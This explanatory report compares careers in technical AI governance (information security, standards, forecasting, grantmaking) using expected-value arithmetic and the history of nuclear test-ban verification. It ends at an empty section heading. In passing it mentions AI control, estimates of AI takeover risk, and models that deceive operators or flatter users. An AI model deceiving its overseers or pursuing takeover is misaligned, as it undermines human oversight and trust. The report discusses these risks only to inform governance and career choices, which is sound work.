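# Technical Work for AI Governance as a Career: Information Security, Standards, Forecasting and Grantmaking Compared

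## What technical work for AI governance is

Technical governance work is technical work whose main effect is to help rules, agreements and oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) succeed. The people who do it protect AI models from theft, write technical standards, measure and forecast AI progress, or decide which projects get money. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a catalogue of the field's unsolved problems by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, defines AI governance as a whole as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI.

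Officials sometimes agree on a goal that nobody can tell them how to reach. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required AI developers to report any training run above a set amount of computation. President Trump later revoked the order, but any successor would face the same difficulty. To tell whether a distant data centre is training a very large model, a government has to distinguish that job from other uses of the same chips, such as running a finished model for customers. Data-centre operators and cloud companies already collect high-level data on their customers' jobs, but when Reuel and colleagues reviewed the question, it was still unclear whether those data were enough to classify a job reliably without exposing the customer's secrets. Customers can also try to disguise a job by adding noise to the pattern of chip use or by splitting the work among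 several accounts, providers or sites. Legislation can't solve these problems, so somebody has to build the classifier and test whether it can be fooled.

Rules can also fail because their technical terms are slightly wrong. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China based on their technical specifications. Nvidia's A800 chip complied with the rule, could still do complex AI work, and sold very well in China until the government tightened the rule a year later.

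### Weights and training computation

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, the model weights. Training sets these weights. To train a language model, a computer has the model predict what comes next in a passage of text, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments of words, or tokens. Running the trained model takes only the weights, some software and suitable chips, so whoever copies the weights can run the model. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

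The unit for training computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. For an ordinary language model the total is roughly

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens),

because each weight takes part in about two operations per token for the prediction and about four for the correction. With 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens that comes to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 139 days. Few organisations can assemble so much hardware, which is why computation appeals to regulators as a thing to count, though Reuel and colleagues call governing it a "blunt instrument". If the developer spreads the job evenly over ten cloud accounts, each provider sees only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, perhaps below the reporting line. How much efficiency a developer loses by training across scattered sites is itself an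 open technical question.

### What counts, and what lies next door

Technical work for AI governance is work that is technical, or draws heavily on technical expertise, and that improves the course of AI mainly by raising the chance that governance measures succeed, rather than by solving technical safety problems or building up the communities that care about them. Finding out that a new kind of measure is feasible also counts, because decision-makers can then pursue it.

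This definition dates from 2022, when the field was tiny. One expert involved in it estimated at the time that 8 to 15 full-time equivalents were doing such work with especially large-scale AI risks in mind. That is one person's guess, and it leaves out the many more people who did similar work, in commercial security for instance, for other reasons. The tasks then on the list were engineering to make rules enforceable (in hardware, in software, and in instruments that detect hidden data centres by their heat or electromagnetic signals), information security, forecasting, standards, grantmaking or management, and advice to policymakers. Four more joined later:

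- model evaluations, which test how safe a model is;
- AI control, meaning systems and practices for overseeing and constraining AI that may not be trustworthy;
- forecasts of hardware trends;
- cooperative AI, which applies game theory, machine learning and decision theory to the design of AI systems that avoid costly failures to coordinate.

Reuel and colleagues instead divide the field by the capacities that governance needs. They name six, but do not claim that the six are separate or that the list is complete.

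| Capacity | What it lets people do | An unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluate AI systems and their wider effects | Telling training apart from other computing work |
| Access | Examine models and data at an acceptable cost to privacy | Giving outside researchers access to a company's model |
| Verification | Check developers' claims about their systems | Confirming where a chip is and what it has computed |
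| Security | Guard AI components against theft, misuse and tampering | Preventing model theft |
| Operationalization | Turn principles and laws into procedures and standards | Translating governance goals into requirements |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Follow how AI and its effects are changing | Predicting future developments |

Security has its own row, standards-writing falls mostly under operationalization, and forecasting under ecosystem monitoring. Grantmaking doesn't belong to a single row, because grantmakers support other people's work, which can fall under any of them. The data-centre classifier falls under assessment and verification, so none of the four careers involves building it, though a forecaster may help choose the threshold and a grantmaker may fund the engineers.

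Technical safety research and non-technical policy work are neighbouring careers that draw on some of the same people, and they serve as the comparison here. Technical safety research aims to make AI systems themselves behave safely. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a system). Non-technical policy work is drafting, advocacy, law, diplomacy and administration that do not depend on technical skill.

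Technical work for AI governance overlaps with safety research. Reuel and colleagues exclude work that directly improves the safety of AI systems, except where it supports governance, which is a wide exception. For example, a regulator can decide what to forbid using the same evaluation that a developer uses to decide what to repair. AI control is even closer to safety research. Reuel and colleagues also warn against expecting technical fixes for problems that are often disputes about values. Deciding which countries have a say in international AI rules, for example, is mainly a non-technical problem. They add that many of the tools they discuss are speculative and that some could do harm. A mechanism that reports on the largest training runs could also be used to spy on individuals who use the same hardware legitimately.

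### The institutions and their powers

A technical result helps governance only if some institution acts on it, so what these institutions can do limits what the work can achieve.

The specialist body in the United States is a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and had been renamed again by November 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, which uses the new name, the centre writes guidelines, helps industry develop voluntary standards, signs voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. None of these duties allows it to compel a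 company to act. Much of its published work carries the older acronym, CAISI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The centre then had no permanent leader, and two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story also reports that the centre no longer publishes its research, although NIST's list of the centre's output shows new guidance by late November.

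A separate scheme covers early government access to unreleased models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, told agencies to create a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen calls the definition of a covered model the most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out. Defining a covered model is also a technical task, because whoever designs the test largely determines which models the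 scheme covers.

Outsiders cannot judge how well the agencies did it. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on August 3 that the details were final, but the official did not immediately say what metrics the government would use or how it would report results. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

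Observers disagree about how voluntary the scheme is. A month before the order, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to make such vetting compulsory. But on June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which made them unavailable to the public for nearly three weeks. Two weeks after that decision, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the administration, describes these steps together as de facto licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The events support the narrower claim that developers now know the Commerce Department may respond to a refusal with export controls.

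Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has a larger budget than CAISI, its American counterpart. Neither can force a developer to submit a model. The institute tests models by agreement, some before release, and has run joint tests with CAISI.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law that places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies. From August 2, 2026, the Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Staff will struggle to use these powers if they cannot judge an evaluation.

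Standards bodies include ISO and IEC, which work internationally, and CEN and CENELEC, which work in Europe. Their standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or buyer requires them. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the law it supports, which gives the committee that drafts the standard real influence.

AI companies hold their models' weights and make most of the daily decisions about testing and protection. In September 2026, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. As of a November Associated Press report, the administration had not explained how it would monitor them. Funders have no authority over anyone, but they decide which independent groups can hire. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

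### What each of the four produces

Information security specialists limit who can access model weights, harden servers and networks, check for insider threats, and run mock attacks to show how well these defences hold. Their work is used mainly by AI companies and the firms that run their data centres. Regulators need the same skills, because a developer has little reason to show an unreleased model to an agency that might leak it. The June 2026 order therefore ties government access to requirements on cybersecurity and insider risk. Security at chip companies also matters because if their designs stay secret, the supply chain stays concentrated in a few countries, which may make it easier to govern.

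People who work on standards write definitions, test procedures, thresholds and reporting formats that two strangers can follow and get comparable results. NIST took comments until March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to testing language models. It opened another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment on November 24. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with an AI's help, and "SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI. A third NIST draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, shows how much security and standards overlap. Much basic material is still missing. A 2026 NIST report lists terminology, testing methods and metrics, and training-data practices among the areas that urgently need standards. Regulators, companies and buyers use the finished documents.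 CAISI, for instance, has an agreement with the US General Services Administration to help evaluate AI during federal procurement.

Forecasters produce data sets, trend lines and dated probabilities. Most of the work is measurement and extrapolation rather than engineering, but estimating how much computation went into a model takes technical knowledge when the developer has not published the figure. Legislators can use the results to decide how many FLOP should trigger a legal duty. An enforcement agency can use estimates of what it costs to spread training across many sites to decide whether to look for one enormous site or many modest ones. Funders and researchers use forecasts to judge what is urgent.

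Grantmakers investigate projects and decide which to fund. Some choose among applications. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker finds a gap, designs a project to fill it and recruits a founder. Technical knowledge helps grantmakers judge whether a proposal could work and whether the applicant could carry it out. It also helps them turn a vague worry into a specific problem that a contractor with no interest in AI policy could solve. Most grantmakers focused on AI risk work at foundations, but governments make grants too. The June order directed the White House budget office to look for federal grant money that could go to developers of AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities.

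### Expected value, counterfactual impact and marginal value

Comparing careers by their effects calls for some arithmetic. The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

Expected value calculations subtract bad outcomes, weighted by their probability. In an invented example, an engineer has a 2% chance of preventing a theft that would do 100 units of harm, and a 1% chance of obstructing useful research, which would do 20 units of harm. The expected value is 0.02 × 100 − 0.01 × 20, or 1.8 units.

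Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with this person in the job and what would have happened without them. If the engineer achieves 1.8 units and the employer's second choice would have achieved 1.5, the engineer adds 0.3, or somewhat more if the second choice does something useful elsewhere. Marginal value is what one more person or dollar adds. If ten engineers together achieve 12 units, they average 1.2 each, but if an eleventh raises the total to only 12.4, the marginal value is 0.4. For someone deciding whether to become the eleventh, the relevant number is the marginal value, not the average.

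Technical governance work usually has to meet at least two conditions to succeed: the tool has to work, and an institution has to adopt it. If a team has a 40% chance of building a reliable workload classifier, and governments have a 10% chance of adopting it if it works, the chance that they ever use it is 4%. Better engineering could raise that to at most 10%. Policy work that doubled the chance of adoption would raise it to 8%, but would achieve nothing if the classifier were never built.

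## Arguments about where technical people do most good

People who advise technically skilled workers disagree about whether missing tools or institutions that won't act more often hold AI governance back. The answer affects whether an engineer does more good by building tools, helping to pass laws that would use them, or working on model safety instead of governance.

### The argument from measurement and cost

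Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, makes the case for building tools in *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* (2026). The argument has three premises:

1. Safety work inside AI companies does little to change the incentives of AI development. Without outside pressure it depends on the priorities of company leaders, who answer to commercial pressure and to the race with their rivals.
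2. A technical person who moves into politics gives up their comparative advantage, and does so in a crowded field full of experienced operators.
3. The obstacles to governance are often technical. Regulators can't regulate what nobody can measure, and good practices don't become standard until they are cheap and easy to copy.

Steinhardt concludes that technology to measure AI and make oversight cheaper is currently the most effective thing people with strong technical skills can build. This conclusion favours the author's own line of work, since Steinhardt published a founders' letter in 2024 for Transluce, an organisation that builds evaluation tools.

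The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Measurements can guide strategy, as when officials use a public trend line to estimate how soon models will cross a legal threshold. They can also make companies compete. AI developers already advertise their rank on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and Steinhardt expects that good public scores for deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) would create similar pressure. Finally, a repeatable test makes a legal duty enforceable. The EU AI Act requires evaluations that use "standardized protocols and tools reflecting the state-of-the-art", but until shared tests exist, each developer largely decides how to measure its own system, and regulators can't compare the results.

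Cost matters because careful testing is slow. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, often spends person-months on one set of tests. Its staff have to record how skilled people perform on the same tasks, run many trials, and work out by hand why a model succeeded or failed. Outside audits are also difficult because companies want to keep their weights, training data and logs secret. Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of hardware, could let an auditor analyse a model without being able to copy its weights. Cryptographic proofs could let a company demonstrate facts about its training without revealing the method. Steinhardt supports the general pattern with examples from climate policy, food safety and the COVID-19 pandemic.

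Steinhardt's first premise is too broad, because the cost argument also applies to safety research. If researchers make a safe model as cheap and capable as an unsafe one, companies lose their commercial reason to prefer the unsafe one. *Alignment tax*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers publish, uses "tax" for the performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. It credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between reducing the tax and making companies and governments willing to pay it. The premise therefore holds only for safety methods that stay expensive.

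Even Koonin (2026), a sceptic about regulating frontier AI development, supports the third premise by listing verification among the main difficulties. But Koonin treats this difficulty as a structural feature of the technology that makes enforcement fundamentally different from enforcement of earlier dual-use technologies. If that is right, a few hundred more engineers would make violations somewhat easier to detect but would not make enforcement reliable.

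### The shortage of technical people in policy

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, shares most of Steinhardt's outlook but in effect disputes the second premise. In August 2024 it moved AI governance and policy above technical safety research in its list of careers. The reasons given in its *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) include experts' growing interest in technical governance, a large increase in vacancies, and industry's efforts to block new rules. The update also argues that even a safety breakthrough would probably need policies to support it before companies deployed it consistently.

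80,000 Hours' more recent review, *Technical governance*, starts with the US House of Representatives' 369 to 22 vote in January 2026 to close a loophole that let companies use export-controlled chips remotely through the cloud. The review argues that, with majorities like that, agreeing on the goal is easier than writing a rule that a company can't sidestep, as Nvidia did with its A800 chip. It says that there are far more openings than qualified people, that many of these jobs need less technical depth than applicants assume, and that the ability to explain a technical point to a legislator's staff often matters more than research at the frontier. 80,000 Hours' *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI* reports from experts in Washington that a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning can be highly sought after there. *Position* (2024),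 a paper addressed to machine-learning researchers, argues that regulators assume technical foundations that don't yet exist, and calls for research to close the gap and more technical expertise inside governing institutions.

If these accounts are correct, an engineer who joins a ministry or a legislative office keeps their comparative advantage, because technical skill is rarer there than in a laboratory. The second premise would then apply mainly to engineers who become campaigners or lobbyists and stop using their technical knowledge.

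80,000 Hours describes the shortage more confidently than its evidence supports, since it relies largely on what experts told it rather than on counts of applicants and posts. The same review says that AI companies pay technical staff much more than governments and think tanks do, and that the gap widens with seniority. Some posts may therefore stay empty because of the salary, and such vacancies are little evidence of how much a new hire would change. 80,000 Hours also does not use the shortage to decide which career is best for a particular person. Its reviews of technical governance, US government policy work and safety research all include the same sentence, which says that the career may be the best way for someone well suited to it to have a social impact.

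### The case for technical safety research

One argument is that governance can achieve only what safety methods make possible, so people who can improve those methods should do so. Suppose a legislature forbids the release of any model unless its developer can show that it won't deceive its operators. If no method can show this, the law either bans all new models or requires paperwork that proves nothing. Better measurement would expose deceptive models, but developers would still need a way to make them honest.

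According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, the work is hard because a safety method has to leave the system useful enough to compete with less safe ones and keep working as systems become more capable. The review estimated that in 2022 only about 300 people worldwide were working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI. It also points out that a safety researcher can later move into governance, which benefits from technical training. Moving the other way is presumably harder, so someone unsure between the two has a reason to start with research.

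The main reply is that companies don't use the methods they have. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a summer 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, cites SaferAI's ratings of companies' risk management. The best company scored 35%, and a company that copied every good practice in the industry would have scored 59%. The essay also quotes Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who once thought that solving misalignment would take fundamental insights. Shlegeris now thinks that about 40 known measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove much of the problem, but has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to carry out.

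Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, has tried to estimate how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Greenblatt first put the risk at about 45% if the world makes roughly today's effort and about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement, but later raised the second figure to about 19%. These are one researcher's judgements, and so large a revision is a reason to hold them loosely. They also leave room for the opposing case, because on the later figures even a very good agreement would leave more than two-fifths of the risk, and better safety methods would be an obvious way to reduce it further. SaferAI's 59% can be read the same way, since the remaining 41 points represent practices that no company follows, perhaps because nobody has worked out how.

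Safety research can also build political will. In every presentation to policymakers, CeSIA's head shows an experiment on misaligned behaviour by AI agents, and calls it the best available demonstration that leading models could be dangerous.

### The case for non-technical policy work

Governments act through votes, budgets and enforcement decisions, often in a short period when attention is high. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* argues that people already inside government are the ones who can use such a period. Politicians have no time to master every subject and rely on staff they trust, so even fairly junior staff can make a big difference. It also argues that implementation, such as negotiating between agencies and drafting language that holds up, is often a bigger bottleneck than ideas. Its example is the opioid crisis, where Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018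 with broad public support, yet deaths kept rising through 2022. This was partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl drove the increase, a problem that better tools for counting prescriptions would not have solved.

An essay by the head of CeSIA makes the case more strongly, arguing that good tools go unused without political will. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Experts have recommended this for years, it is fairly cheap, and the US government's AI Action Plan mentions it, but no law required it when the essay appeared. About 40 members of Congress, or 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over it, and the essay names three senators who had introduced bills. US AI governance organisations employed about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The essay recommends a ratio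 nearer one to one, or even three advocates to each researcher. CeSIA is a think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and the author tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

Steinhardt sees an appetite for regulation among voters and policymakers, while CeSIA's head sees very little sense of urgency. Polls are compatible with both views. In one poll that 80,000 Hours cites, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But when Gallup asks people to name the most important problem facing the country, only about 1% of answers are AI, so a legislator who disappoints voters by ignoring it probably loses few votes.

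Defenders of technical work can answer that political will varies by place. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, so good tests might make a difference there even if Congress does nothing. They can also argue that tools should be started early, because a tool may take years to build and a political opening may last only months. *Radical Optionality* recommends building the government's capacity before anyone knows which rules it will need. It assumes that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, that its abilities and dangers are deeply uncertain, and that some government oversight is inevitable. On that view, a tool can be worth building even if it is never used. CeSIA's head replies that basic verification methods are already good enough for a start, and that a crisis will lead to regulation only if advocates have done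 the groundwork.

The two camps are closer than their conclusions suggest, and disagree mainly about what share of effort should go to technical governance work. *The current bottleneck is political will* still recommends some of this work, including auditing the danger thresholds that companies publish, working out what the EU's AI Office should require of those companies, and building a shared library of safeguards that any developer could install.

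### One more worker, as a product

The arguments so far make claims about different quantities, and a formula helps to keep them apart. The expected value of one more technical governance worker is roughly

value = A × M × I × C,

where

- A is the chance that an institution acts on the problem;
- M is the chance that, if it acts, the technical piece is what it is missing;
- I is the improvement that the piece would then bring;
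- C is the worker's counterfactual share of that improvement.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an engineer joins a team building an audit tool for a proposed rule. The rule has a 30% chance of being adopted (A), there is a 40% chance that the institution can't make it work without the tool (M), and the engineer raises the chance that the tool gets built by 5 percentage points (C). If a rule that works is worth 100 units more than one that doesn't, the engineer adds 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 × 0.05, or 0.6 units. A policy adviser might instead raise the chance of adoption from 30% to 31%. If nobody builds the tool, the rule works only in the 60% of cases where the institution already has what it needs, so the adviser adds 0.01 × 0.6 × 100, also 0.6 units. If the tool is certain to exist, the adviser adds 1 unit. The two jobs are complements, because success in one raises the value of the other.

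A similar calculation compares safety research with governance. Let S be the chance that a working safety method exists in time, and G the chance that companies and governments adopt it. If success needs both, and the two are independent, its probability is S × G. With the illustrative values S = 0.5 and G = 0.2, raising G by one percentage point adds 0.005 to that probability, while raising S by one point adds 0.002. The factor with the lower probability is the better one to work on, because each gain in it is multiplied by the higher one. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses the same structure to compare work on civilisation's survival with work on how good the future will be if it survives. With survival at 80% and the quality of the future at 10% of its maximum, a point on quality is worth eight times a point on survival.

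Adoption (G) depends on both the political will to act (W) and the governance tools to act with (T), so that G = W × T. The value of 0.2 for G could come from W = 0.25 and T = 0.8, which is roughly what CeSIA's head describes. A unit of progress is then worth 0.4 on will, 0.2 on safety methods and 0.125 on tools. It could equally come from W = 0.8 and T = 0.25, which is closer to Steinhardt's view. A unit of progress is then worth 0.4 on tools, 0.2 on safety methods and 0.125 on will. So the two can agree about how likely adoption is and still give a young engineer opposite advice. Safety research comes second in both cases, so it is a fairly safe choice for someone who can't tell which view is right.

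The comparison between methods and adoption changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption (illustrative numbers) | Value of effort on adoption | Value of effort on methods |
|---|---|---|
| Success needs both | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Either is enough | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both needed; three times as many people work on adoption | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| Both needed; this person is three times better at methods | 0.5 | 0.6 |
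| Both needed; three times better at methods, but twice as many people work on them | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If either factor is enough alone, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − S)(1 − G), or 0.6. It is then better to work on the likelier factor, because extra effort on adoption matters only where methods fail, and methods fail less often than adoption does. A safety method that costs nothing might be enough because companies would use it without being told to. A strong enough agreement might also be enough if governments held back dangerous systems for as long as no method existed. Both cases are possible, but they seem less likely than the case where success needs both factors.

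### Crowding and personal fit

The crowding rows assume that each doubling of a field's workforce brings the same amount of progress, so a newcomer to a field three times as large adds a third as much. Applying this to real careers requires deciding whom to count. Steinhardt calls politics crowded, while CeSIA's head estimates that about 500 people work in all of non-technical AI safety governance and guesses that perhaps five in France meet policymakers and journalists. They can both be right, because many of the people trying to influence politics have other aims. The CeSIA essay reports that the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists worked on the EU's digital laws in 2025, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament, but most of them want other things. Opponents make an institution less likely to act, which is different from the diminishing returns of adding more people to the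 same job. Advocacy may also depend less on novelty than research does, since officials take a message more seriously when several independent people repeat it.

Sources define personal fit differently, which affects estimates of a person's impact. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* defines it as a person's chance of succeeding in a job compared to average, while EA Forum's *Personal fit* defines it as a person's productivity divided by that of the other people likely to take the job, which is closer to counterfactual impact. A strong engineer may be much better than the average engineer but only slightly better than the next applicant to a famous laboratory.

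A threefold difference in fit is plausible. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5% of companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, account for more than two-thirds of the total market value. Bestselling writers in the top 1% spend more than 25 times as long on the *New York Times* list as the median bestselling writer. But these fields reward winners unusually heavily, and the figures describe past results. Daniel and Todd themselves ask whether anyone can identify top performers in advance. People who assume they will be three times better at research are predicting their own performance, usually from little data.

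When several people can coordinate, the best arrangement may put someone in their second-best job. Suppose a unit of research is worth as much as a unit of policy work. Ana would produce 3 units in research or 2 in policy, and Ben would produce 2 in research or 0.5 in policy. Both are more productive in research, but suppose each job needs one person. Ana in research and Ben in policy would produce 3.5 units, while Ana in policy and Ben in research would produce 4. Ana should then go into policy, even though she is the better researcher.

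Multiplying averages can also mislead when the quantities are correlated. For example, there might be two equally likely futures. In one, governments care about AI and an institution acts with probability 0.5, but many others are building tools, so the worker's share is 0.05. In the other, the probability of action is 0.1 and the share is 0.25. The product is 0.025 in each future, so the correct average is also 0.025. Multiplying the average probability (0.3) by the average share (0.15) gives 0.045, almost double. Forethought found a larger effect in another example, where accounting for such a correlation made progress on survival five times less valuable than it had first appeared.

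### Tools that serve bad ends

The improvement, I, can also be negative, because a tool for governing AI gives power to whoever controls it. A detector of hidden data centres could help an inspector enforce a treaty, but it could also help an authoritarian government shut down its critics' computers. *How do we govern AI well?* includes this danger in its definition of the problem. Under that definition, pursuing the capacity to govern AI can itself cause "catastrophic governance failures", so capacity alone does not count as success.

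If b is the benefit of a tool in good hands, h the harm in bad hands and q the chance of misuse, the expected improvement is (1 − q)b − qh. If the harm is four times the benefit, the expected improvement falls to zero at q = 0.2. Above that, the tool does more harm than good on average, so anything that usually makes the work more valuable, such as a higher chance that governments adopt the tool, increases the expected harm. Engineers can reduce both q and h through design. A device that reports only whether a training run crossed a legal limit gives an abuser less information than a full record of what every customer computed. The value of the work also depends on what governments would do without it, since a state that wants surveillance may build a cruder tool of its own.

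The comparison careers carry risks too. 80,000 Hours warns that work inside government has a higher risk of accidental harm than most governance paths, partly because a harmful policy is much harder to reverse than a mistaken think-tank report. It also notes that some safety researchers believe others' strategies increase the danger. According to CeSIA's head, Dean Ball objects that early regulation locks in the wrong approach. The reply is that if the chance of a takeover is about 50%, the risk of doing nothing is far greater than the risk of lock-in. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely has little reason to accept that reply and should give much more weight to the harms of governance.

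### What only evidence can supply

Argument can show how these quantities combine, but estimating them requires evidence. The estimate of A depends on how often institutions have adopted technical tools once they existed, and the estimate of M depends on whether past rules failed because they lacked a measurement or because they lacked votes. For I, the relevant facts include how much harder a security measure makes it to steal a model, and whether officials who received a good forecast decided differently because of it. Estimating C requires data on who else applies for the same jobs and what happens to projects that a funder turns down. Estimating q, the chance of misuse, requires a record of what governments have done with inspection powers they already had.

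## What arms control, emissions rules and food safety suggest

Steinhardt's historical examples of technology making governance possible are mostly successes. Arms control is a harder test, because scholars have recorded its failures in detail.

### The nuclear test ban

People demanded a ban on nuclear tests before there was a way to verify one. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one man, and many physicians and biologists warned of harm worldwide. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that tests in the air and at sea were fairly easy to detect, but a deep underground explosion could be detected from a distance only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. When Eastern and Western experts met in Geneva in July 1958, they had data from only one contained underground explosion,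 the American Rainier test of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT).

The experts recommended a worldwide network of 160 to 170 land stations, which they expected to identify 90% of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Within months American officials said that newer tests put the threshold nearer 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, but by the early 1970s it was clear that the number was about zero.

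Part of the error lay in the formula that converts seismic magnitude (m) into explosive yield in kilotons (Y). In 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, but the yield at that magnitude depends on the local rock:

| Site and relation | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|
| Nevada, as US experts then believed: m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y | 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, as reported in 1981: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | about 10 kilotons |
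| Main Soviet site, as reported in 1992: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 2.5 kilotons |

The American proposal would therefore have limited tests at the main Soviet site to about a quarter of the yield allowed in Nevada, but American negotiators did not know this.

More data did not settle the argument. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes a second technical meeting in late 1959, where American and Soviet scientists interpreted the same seismic records along national lines. The Soviets left out stations with unusually weak readings and estimated that about 3,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans kept those stations and estimated 25,000, which would have made monitoring much harder. The Americans also presented a theory that a bomb set off in a huge cavity could produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. Physicists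 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had developed the theory at the suggestion of Edward Teller, who opposed a ban. But Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, also defended the theory, so it was more than a political manoeuvre.

The US government responded by funding better seismology. National support for the field had been about $0.7 million a year. An official panel recommended about $18 million a year for improvements, and the government provided money on that scale through Project Vela. Vela's engineers set up about 125 standard stations, most of them abroad. According to *Seismograph diplomacy*, the host countries did not learn the network's full surveillance purpose. Seismologists also found a reliable way to tell explosions from shallow earthquakes. When the two produce equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than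 six times larger. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the level the United States had wanted in 1963.

By then the negotiators had settled for a partial ban. In early 1963 President Kennedy wanted 8 to 10 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. Even if they had agreed on a number, Congress apparently would not have approved a complete ban. The treaty signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it had no verification provisions and allowed underground testing to continue. Over the next three decades governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. The United Nations adopted a comprehensive treaty in 1996, but it had still not entered into force when Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna wrote its history in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*.

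Richards and Zavales conclude that doubts about seismology did a good deal to prevent a complete test ban in 1963. But a treaty was not adopted until nearly thirty years after the instruments reached the required standard. A 1974 agreement that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons also suggests that measurement was not the main obstacle. American officials had considered caps of 75, 100 and 150 kilotons, and stations outside the testing country could readily monitor all three. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the officials probably chose 150 kilotons because it interfered least with the US weapons programme.

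Technical work may even have slowed the talks. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* reports that seismologists developed methods that many scientists and diplomats found acceptable, then kept refining them even though the error rate was already low. Critics, some with an interest in continued testing, replied that nobody could be absolutely certain of catching a violator. The account gives no dates, names or error rates. It fits the 1958 to 1963 negotiations poorly, because American estimates of the error were high and often wrong at the time.

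There is better evidence that opponents of a ban exploited whatever uncertainty remained. The National Academies describe opponents in the executive branch and Congress who treated new technical findings as conclusive proof that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban. Van der Vink and Paine find the same tactic in the 1980s, when US officials spoke of "likely" Soviet violations of the 150-kiloton cap. A few Soviet tests did appear to exceed the cap, but all fell within the scatter expected if every test had complied. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and he and van der Vink both clearly favour a ban, but the statistical point doesn't depend on their politics.

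### Inspectors at a missile plant

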